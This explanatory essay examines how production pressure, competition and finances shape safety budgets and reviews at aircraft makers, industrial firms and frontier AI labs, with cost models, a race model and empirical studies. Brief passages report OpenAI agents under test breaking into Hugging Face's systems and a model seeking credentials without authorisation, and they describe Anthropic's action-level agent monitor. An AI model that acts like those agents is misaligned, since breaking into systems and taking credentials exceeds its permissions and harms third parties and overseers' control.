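# How company culture and pressure for speed affect safety spending and safety review in AI, car and aircraft firms

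## What safety budgets and safety reviews are, and how culture can affect them

A safety budget is the money, staff, computing power and time that a firm gives to finding and reducing the harm its product can do. A precautionary review is a check made before anyone has seen the product do harm, which the product must pass before the firm trains it further, uses it or releases it. Aircraft makers, car makers and AI companies all have both in some form. Regulators require part of this work, and the firm's managers decide the rest.

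Those managers can shrink a safety budget or hurry a review without breaking any rule. Two features of technology firms may make this more likely. One is fast iteration, the habit of releasing a product early and improving it in use. The other is founder control, a founder's power over the firm through votes, board seats, the chief executive's post or personal standing. Engineers and sociologists have studied for decades how haste affects safety in aviation, spaceflight and the chemical and nuclear industries. The same question now applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

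### Four decisions between plan and release

The Boeing 737 MAX is a convenient example because investigators reconstructed its development in detail after two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019.

When its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing first had to decide whether to spend more on designing a new aircraft or less on modifying the existing 737. Modification was also faster, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*). Boeing chose to modify the 737, but the new engines were larger than the airframe was designed for and changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

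According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. The company argued to regulators that the software's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

Boeing also had to make decisions about risk acceptance, which means judging, explicitly or not, that a known danger is small enough to go ahead. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, whose failure could activate it. Somebody judged each change acceptable, so the danger could grow considerably without anyone having to approve all of it at once.

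The last requirement is stop authority, the power to halt a launch or a training run without the consent of those who want it to proceed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally had that power, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis, and FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns.

An AI lab makes the same decisions when it divides computing power and researchers between safety work and new capabilities, and when it sets how many days or weeks evaluators get with a model before release. It also has to decide which dangerous abilities it will tolerate and who can hold back a model. Several labs have published some of these decisions in safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

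### Safety culture, speed norms and production pressure

Safety culture means the habits and beliefs that determine how people in an organisation weigh safety when nobody is enforcing a rule. Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, had a bad habit of handling routine anomalies informally, without systematic reporting or analysis. By the time of the accident, their practice had moved far from the written procedures.

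Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in their report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve. *Safety Culture* also says that a nuclear plant operator should declare that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary, employ enough experienced people to do the work "without undue haste or pressure", and keep an independent internal unit that checks safety practice and reports to senior management. On this understanding, safety budgets and reporting lines are part of safety culture.

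Many later writers dropped that half of the term's meaning. Silbey's literature review, *Taming Prometheus* (2009), found that writers often reduce safety culture to the attitudes of individual workers, frequently those with the least authority. This puts the blame for accidents on junior staff and hides conflicts of interest and differences in power. Her objection matters a good deal for founder-controlled firms, where the founder has the most influence over deadlines.

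A speed norm is a shared expectation in a firm that shipping early is good and that delay must be justified. Kroll and colleagues list "permanent and relentless rush work" and a culture of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster that they see widely in information technology, though they rely on insiders to recognise these conditions and do not count the firms that have them. An ordinary release plan can contain a speed norm, for example if a product is released in stages and each stage follows automatically unless somebody proves that the last one failed. A tester with a serious but unproven worry could not stop the next stage under that plan, but could if the firm required positive evidence of safety before each stage, as Barkett and colleagues recommend for AI.

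Production pressure comes from deadlines, rivals or finances, and it pushes a firm to spend less time and money on safety. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of petrochemical plants, where competition and deregulation have increased this pressure. Owners contract out maintenance, some of the riskiest work on the site, to firms whose employees are inexperienced, poorly trained and poorly paid.

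A firm can have a norm of hurrying without being under pressure to do so. A rich company with no close rival may still hurry out of habit, and more money or a later deadline might change nothing there. Either would help a cautious company near bankruptcy, which may otherwise cut tests that its staff value.

### Five explanations of organisational accidents

Managers may know the danger and put a price on it. Criminologists use the term "amoral calculator" for a manager who breaks a safety rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, names the Ford Pinto as a famous case in support. Documents showed that Ford executives had compared the cost of redesigning the car with a money value for the lives that would be lost without a redesign. If this account is right,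 a fast-moving firm cuts safety work when each month saved is worth more than the expected fine, and larger fines will slow it down. The wider evidence is thin, however, and Vaughan cites Grabosky's 1989 analysis of seventeen cases of misconduct, all in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took a bleaker view after Three Mile Island. In some systems, parts interact in ways that designers cannot foresee, which he called complexity, and failures spread before anyone can step in, which he called tight coupling. Small faults in such a system will eventually combine into a "normal accident", however hard people try to prevent it. Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Such accidents can happen without haste, but haste produces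 more small faults that can combine. So a fast-moving firm should have its accident sooner than a slow firm with the same design, but both should expect one. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow defined his terms too vaguely. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate.

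Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure and staff push it away from overload, so practice drifts toward the limit of safety. Backup defences conceal the drift, because breaching one of several has no visible effect. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium, people in separate departments had each tried to save costs when making choices about its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable, and none could easily see the combined result. Stronger pressure should speed up the drift. Rasmussen thought a safety campaign could hold back the drift only while the campaign kept up continuous counter-pressure, and that people would tend to use up any extra margin engineers gave them.

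Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a breach of a safety standard comes to seem normal because no disaster followed. She developed it from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The official report had pointed toward calculated misconduct by managers, but Vaughan concluded that the disaster resulted from mistakes. When a firm releases products often, uneventful releases add up quickly, and each one can make the next breach easier to approve. Threats of punishment are likely to have little effect on such a firm, since its staff believe they are acting safely.

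Research on high-reliability organisations gives more reason for optimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited this record to the habits of dwelling on small failures, distrusting simple explanations and deferring to those who know the equipment. If they are right, a fast-moving firm could be safe if it acquired the same habits. Leveson and colleagues doubt this because the research covered only a handful of organisations, most of which had slack built into them. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. If the slack explains much of the good record, a firm that removes slack to move faster cannot rely on good habits to make up for it.

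An accident alone rarely shows which of these explanations is right. Perrow saw Three Mile Island as a normal accident, while Barkett and colleagues point to informal workarounds that had become standard practice. Rasmussen listed the Bhopal chemical disaster among his cases of drift, but *Accidents, Normal* attributes it to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Near-misses are ambiguous too. Leveson and colleagues say that the long record of mishaps with American nuclear weapons could be evidence of luck or of robust defences.

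A firm's response to a change in its circumstances is more informative. If larger fines make a hurried firm more careful, its managers were probably weighing the penalties against the gains from hurrying. The studies that Vaughan reviews mostly found that deterrence had little or no effect, though it had some effect in some situations. This is evidence against such calculation as a general explanation, but it may still explain particular cases.

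### Four kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Accident inquiries give the most detail about who knew what and when. Their main weakness is that they study only firms that had accidents. If investigators find a tight deadline and a weak safety team behind a fatal accident, they do not examine firms with the same deadline and an equally weak team whose products killed nobody, so they cannot tell how often that combination ends in deaths. Hindsight also biases inquiries. About eight months after the Bhopal gas leak, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar but much smaller leak. Government inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before. They returned after the accident, found "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company.

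The main advantage of statistical studies of many firms is that they include firms that had no accident. Vaughan reports that such studies have consistently found a correlation between economic strain and rule-breaking. However, the figures describe whole firms and not how anyone reached a decision, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish an amoral calculator from a well-meaning engineer under pressure. Safety is also hard to measure. A recall is a maker's formal repair or withdrawal of a product with a safety defect, and a rise in recalls can mean that the products got worse or that the maker became quicker to admit faults. Death counts can be incomplete too. The petrochemical industry's safety statistics leave out deaths among contractors' employees, which appear under other headings.

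Company disclosures are often the only source on how much a firm spends on safety or how long it tests, and the firm chooses what to disclose. The IAEA's advisers expected every nuclear organisation to respond to their description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already". Relying on self-reporting is a bigger problem in AI, because the labs themselves define, run and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them. Changes to a lab's safety framework are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect experience or weakening standards. As a partial test, Barkett and colleagues suggest that a revision looks like learning if it follows new safety findings and like normalization of deviance if it follows a competitor's moves.

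Staff testimony can reveal what a company does not disclose. Barkett and colleagues point to public accounts by former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and say that several accounts by departed researchers describe standards eroding while nothing visibly went wrong. But people who leave and speak out are not a random sample of employees, because contented colleagues have less reason to go public and unhappy ones who depend on the firm for their income have a reason to keep quiet. Interviewing those who stay does not fully solve the problem. Vaughan notes that a person answering a questionnaire is not under the constraints that shape routine decisions at work. Barkett and colleagues propose placing many such accounts on one timeline with policy changes and competitive events, and giving more weight to claims on which independent witnesses agree.

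## How financial pressure and competition reduce safety spending

Even a firm that cares only about money has some reason to spend on safety, because accidents are expensive. How much it spends should depend on how much of the damage it would have to pay for, what the safety work costs and how likely its managers think an accident is. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how strongly each of these affects the safety budget.

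### A model of the safety budget

Suppose that a product will cause a major accident with probability p0 if the firm does no safety work, and that x million dollars of safety work reduces the probability to p0·e^(−kx). The number k measures how effective the work is. An accident does total damage L, and the firm bears a share λ of it. Each dollar of safety work costs the firm c dollars, including the cost of delay. The firm's total expected cost is then

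c·x + λ·L·p0·e^(−kx)

One more unit of safety work costs c and reduces the firm's expected loss by k·p0·λ·L·e^(−kx). The firm does best if it keeps spending until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

x* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·λ·L/c)

If k·p0·λ·L is smaller than c, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the firm does no safety work at all.

Suppose p0 is 10%, L is $10 billion and k is 0.05 per $1 million, so that every $14 million of safety work halves the risk. A firm that bears the whole loss and has no delay to worry about (λ = 1 and c = 1) should do about $78 million of safety work, which leaves a risk of 0.2%.

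Few firms would bear the whole loss. A company worth $1 billion goes bankrupt once it loses that much, so it would bear only about a tenth of the loss from a $10 billion accident (λ ≈ 0.1). Its best choice is to spend $32 million on safety and accept a 2% risk of an accident. This saves the company $46 million but adds $180 million to the expected damage, and nine-tenths of that increase falls on other people.

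Delays caused by testing reduce safety work further. If each $1 million of testing also costs the firm $1 million in postponed sales, c doubles to 2. The firm then does only $18 million of safety work, compared with $32 million if testing caused no delay, and accepts a risk of 4%. Including the postponed sales, this work costs it $37 million, so its managers could truthfully say that safety had become more expensive for them, even though they were doing little more than half as much of it.

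Halving the managers' estimate of p0 has the same effect on the budget as doubling c, but managers who underestimate p0 do not know how much risk they are accepting. If they believe p0 is 5% when it is 10%, they will think the remaining risk is half its true size. An overconfident founder could cut a safety budget in this way without wanting to save money.

| Firm's situation | λ | c | Believed p0 | Safety work | True remaining risk |
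|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | 1 | 1 | 10% | $78m | 0.2% |
| Bears a tenth of the loss | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | $32m | 2% |
| Bears a tenth, and delay is costly | 0.1 | 2 | 10% | $18m | 4% |
| Bears a tenth and underestimates the danger | 0.1 | 1 | 5% | $18m | 4% |
| Bears a tenth, delay is costly, and it underestimates the danger | 0.1 | 2 | 5% | $4m | 8% |

Each doubling of c cuts the safety budget by $14 million whatever the budget's size, which is 18% of a $78 million budget and 43% of a $32 million one. So pressure for speed should do the most harm in firms that already bear little of the damage they can cause.

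### How a race changes the choice

A firm has more to lose from delay when a rival might finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's choices matter.

Each team in the model has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as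 bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to that team, where e is the enmity between the teams, so it gains s·e·ε/μ. But it already had an even chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(2e). With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, both teams settle on s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time, although disaster is the worst outcome for both.

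The risk falls as μ rises, because cutting corners seldom changes who wins when teams differ greatly in capability. At μ = 2, the risk disappears for two teams that know nothing about either's capability, but it returns when they learn more. Suppose both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The second team can win only by taking even less care than the leader, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. The leader therefore cuts its safety to that level. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at its maximum (e = 1), it accepts an 80% risk of disaster to stay ahead.

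The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster at μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

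These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the winning team takes the whole market, and nobody can sue or regulate it. The teams fully share in any disaster, so the model leaves out firms that harm strangers and pay for only a tenth of the damage. Safety work also has no commercial value. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected to this last assumption, arguing that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world.

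Competition can encourage safety spending to the extent that customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Buyers will avoid an AI system that often deletes their files. They are much less likely to notice a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that harms mostly other people, and a firm that spends money to remove that chance may earn nothing from it. The economist Nancy Rose makes a similar point about airlines. Safer airlines can expect to pay less for insurance and wages and to charge higher fares, but if an airline knows more about its own safety than passengers, staff and insurers do, these rewards may not lead it to spend the right amount on safety.

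### Accidents and injuries when money is short

Profits do not appear in the formula for x*, so a rich firm and a poor one with the same λ and c would do the same amount of safety work. However, a shortage of money can change both λ and c. A firm that cannot borrow has to fund safety with money it may need more urgently elsewhere, which raises c. A firm close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, which lowers λ. Accidents should therefore become more common after years of poor financial results.

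Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the number of accidents that 35 large US passenger airlines had each year between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

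This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could also arise because some managers are good at both making money and avoiding accidents. To check, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes any lasting difference in the quality of management. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. This is reasonable evidence that low profits cause accidents, but Rose had no data on safety spending, so she could not observe whether low profits reduced it.

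Rose found the strongest effect among the smaller airlines and no clear effect among the six largest. She suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that the FAA may supervise them more tightly. If supervision is the reason, a regulator can keep a safety budget from falling when profits fall.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government records of worker injuries from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries than average the following year. That increase is larger than existing estimates of how much a government inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries. Debt in one year predicted injuries in the next two, but injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of injuries is unlikely to have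 pushed the companies into debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw still did not regard the link between debt and injuries as strong evidence that debt caused them, and cash flow had no clear relation to injuries when they compared each workplace with itself over time. So they looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due. Changes in the oil price affected how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. Injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changed the injury rate by between 8.4% and 11.9% of its average.

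Each of these comparisons has weaknesses. In the financial crisis, the companies with debts falling due already differed from the others in industry and injury trends. The oil comparison covers only 19 companies. The tax holiday is the most convincing, because injury trends at the two groups of workplaces had been almost identical beforehand. But when Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, just one of their two statistical methods still gave a significant result for the tax holiday. Their best argument is that any hidden factor behind these results would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

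Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly, serious accidents are rare, and managers find it hard to prove to investors that the money achieved anything. Companies generally do not track how much they spend on safety. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

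Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain influence over how managers run it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that this influence made workplaces more dangerous, and attributed the effect to the cost-cutting that creditors demand. Economists have mostly written about the benefits of creditor supervision instead.

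### Accidents and injuries near a financial target

Even a rich firm can feel financial pressure. Managers who might narrowly miss a target may value an extra dollar this quarter far more than usual, which makes c temporarily very high. If they are certain to miss the target or will beat it easily, a small saving on safety won't change the outcome.

In a 2013 study, Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, examined accidents at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline's financial performance was very close to its target. The likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that performance differed from the target in either direction, so an airline doing much worse than in its recent past was less likely to have an accident than one that was only just keeping up.

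This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that poorer airlines are more dangerous, and it may explain why earlier research on airline profits gave contradictory answers. If accidents peak in the middle of the range, a straight line fitted to the data can slope up or down depending on which airlines are in the sample. Rose fitted such a line. Her result and Madsen's could both be right, though, because Rose measured the size of the profit margin and Madsen measured its distance from a goal.

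The 915 accidents in Madsen's data ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, so they are weaker evidence about disasters than readers might assume from the total. He repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents and found the same pattern. He thinks people near a goal unknowingly take risks to reach it. If he is right, a firm could weaken its safety work without anyone deciding to cut it.

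Stock-market targets seem to have a similar effect on factories and warehouses. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met analysts' profit forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, with companies that missed them or beat them by more. The data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records of individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in companies that just made their target, compared with 3.69 in the others. After allowing for other differences between the companies, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher in those that just made their target, depending on the calculation.

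Caskey and Ozel found signs of both cost-cutting and haste. Among companies that just met their target, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee produced more. Discretionary spending is a rough measure of safety spending, since it also includes things like advertising.

The study counts a company that squeezed its workers and made the target as being under pressure, but it puts a company that felt the same pressure, refused to cut corners and missed by a cent in the comparison group. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when companies strain to hit a target and succeed than of how pressure affects companies in general.

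Research on private-equity buyouts supports the idea that targets affect safety separately from debt. A 2020 study, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies and took them private. Buyouts usually add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest should have made safety worse. One explanation is that the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts. Another is that the new owners planned to resell them and wanted a clean safety record to show buyers.

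### Who pays for the harm

In the spending model, a firm that bears more of the damage does more safety work. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and in companies that depended on government contracts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that governments often restrict or refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. Here customers do reward safety, because they check the record before buying. The link was also weaker in heavily unionised industries, where unions negotiate safety rules and help to enforce them.

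Injuries also cost employers money indirectly. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that an additional injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. They warn that the estimate depends on many assumptions. If it is even roughly right, firms bear a substantial part of the cost of injuries to their own staff, yet financial pressure still made those injuries more common.

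People harmed by a product may be customers who could not judge the danger or bystanders who never dealt with the firm. Unlike workers, they cannot ask for higher wages beforehand to make up for the risk. This would probably make λ lower and the effect of financial pressure larger. Less research covers product harm, and studies of worker injuries cannot settle the question, because a firm could neglect warehouse safety and still test its products carefully.

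Rose's and Madsen's airline studies concern product harm, since passengers are customers. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that, in other industries, companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The greater severity suggests that their products were more defective, because companies that were merely quicker to admit faults would probably recall more products with minor defects. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, Kini and colleagues used sudden losses of cash to test whether financial pressure caused the recalls, and the results supported a causal link.

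The closest thing to a direct test of competition is the 1978 deregulation of US airlines, which exposed them to far more competition on fares and routes. Rose's data, which end in 1986, show no sign that accident risk rose after deregulation. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) covers more years and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Raghavan and Rhoades worried that the industry was growing faster than safety was improving, which is a different explanation from airlines cutting their safety budgets to compete.

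### Separating hurry from a lack of money

A firm may cut its safety budget because it has too little money or because stopping work has become too expensive. These causes usually occur together, so the studies of debt and profits cannot fully separate them. Mining data can separate them better, because when the world price of a metal rises, a mine becomes richer but also loses more revenue for each hour it stops for safety work. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term changes in metal prices to study US mines. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose. When a mine gained cash without any increase in the value of its current output, injuries fell.

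Both effects are therefore real, and the cost of stopping was the stronger one in a boom. A frontier AI lab resembles the mine in a boom when it has plenty of investors and its product earns more the sooner it is released. Extra money alone may not make such a lab more careful, whatever it says about its safety spending.

The budget and workforce of NASA's space shuttle programme fell considerably during the 1990s. By the time NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in 2003, the programme's managers were also trying to keep to a demanding launch schedule. The safety budget depended heavily on what the government was willing to pay for the whole programme. Earnings targets and competition for customers cannot explain the cuts, because NASA had no shareholders and the shuttle had no commercial rival. A shortage of money cannot fully explain the shuttle's failures either, because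 NASA had already lost Challenger in 1986, before those cuts began.

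## What frontier AI labs spend on safety

No leading frontier AI lab is known to publish its total spending on safety. This total would be hard to define because much of the labs' safety work also improves their products.

Training a model to do what its users intend makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, keeps them from both criminals and competitors. Staff who monitor for abuse catch people seeking help with cyberattacks and customers who are copying the model. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities before a release also find ordinary faults.

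A lab's safety share therefore depends on what it counts. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power for research and gives 4 to safety research with no commercial use, 6 to testing for dangerous abilities, 10 to training its models to behave well and 5 to monitoring. It could truthfully report a safety share of 4% or 25%. The 25% figure is a better guide to how much the lab does to reduce harm, since safeguards work whatever the motive behind them, while the 4% figure is a better guide to how much the lab will give up for safety. Production pressure is most likely to shrink the research with no commercial use, because customers don't notice when it is cut.

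### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a lab's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 total would be little more than 1% of its 2027 total. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 opinion column, describes the pledge simply as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a far larger commitment.

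OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both its leaders left. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never come close to receiving its 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's signed statement supports at least part of their account.

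Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Under that wording, OpenAI could count safety work on its current products and did not have to give any particular amount to research on controlling future systems. Altman gave no breakdown, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept either version of the promise.

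In August 2026, after OpenAI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5% to the total. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The monitoring is real safety spending, but OpenAI would need some of it for commercial reasons anyway, because a company could hardly sell agents that break into other firms' computers.

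### Anthropic's figures for computing power

Anthropic published more specific figures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research its Claude models do, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Within research driven by AI itself, the share was about 12%.

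News organisations described these percentages differently. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluation as examples of the safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* and Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* both call the work "safety monitoring".

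The difference could be large, because Anthropic monitors its agents heavily. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. If the 6% includes all this checking, less remains for research. Infobae's description seems more likely to be right, since Anthropic measured agent oversight and the allocation of computing power separately.

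Safety's larger share of AI-driven research does not necessarily mean that Anthropic favours safety there. The biggest training runs use enormous computing power but may need few agents, so they would lower safety's share of the overall total without lowering its share of the agents' work.

One week is also a small sample. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and a gap between runs would have raised it. Anthropic chose the week, but it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. OpenAI published a transparency report in the same week as Anthropic's measurements. The report covered six incidents of model misbehaviour, including one in which a model sought credentials without authorisation.

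Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers, so safety research received less than 6% of the company's total. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a fraction r of that went on AI research and development, the computing cost of safety work was

$8.95 billion × r × 6%

This comes to about $130 million if research took a quarter of the total, $270 million if it took half and $400 million if it took three-quarters. The estimate assumes that the July week was typical of the previous six months and that a unit of computing power costs the same whatever its use. It leaves out salaries, which could be a large part of the cost of safety research.

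### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to open its accounts to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It first submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 registration statement, the main document for such a sale in the United States. The filing gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Neither The Indian Express nor Mint reports a safety figure from the version made public on 26 October.

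Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company's legal purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors have to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This duty lets them spend more on safety than would be profitable, but it does not set a minimum for safety spending.

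Computing power was harder for Anthropic to get than money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, against an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that computing power accounted for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. The company told investors that the supply of computing power would be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. A chip used for a safety experiment could therefore have been earning money from a customer.

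Some safety costs take the form of lost revenue, which would not appear in a company's expenses. Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its rules. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so quicker enforcement would reduce its income. Not all of that loss would be a safety cost, however. Mint thinks the rule-breakers probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them.

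Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for its mission. Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and doubts that it holds consistently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, lists Amodei's examples, which include strict filters on biological questions, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the examples were expensive but believes other considerations forced several of the decisions.

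*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing. A company has reason to play this down when it is selling shares and to emphasize it when answering critics who want more caution. Actual spending figures would be better evidence than either kind of statement.

### The cost of a delay

Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that it had delayed the pre-training of a new model by more than a month. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* explains that the company wanted stronger protection against the theft of its weights and other intellectual property. The delay was time spent on security, which benefits the public if it stops a thief from running the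 model without safeguards, and also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

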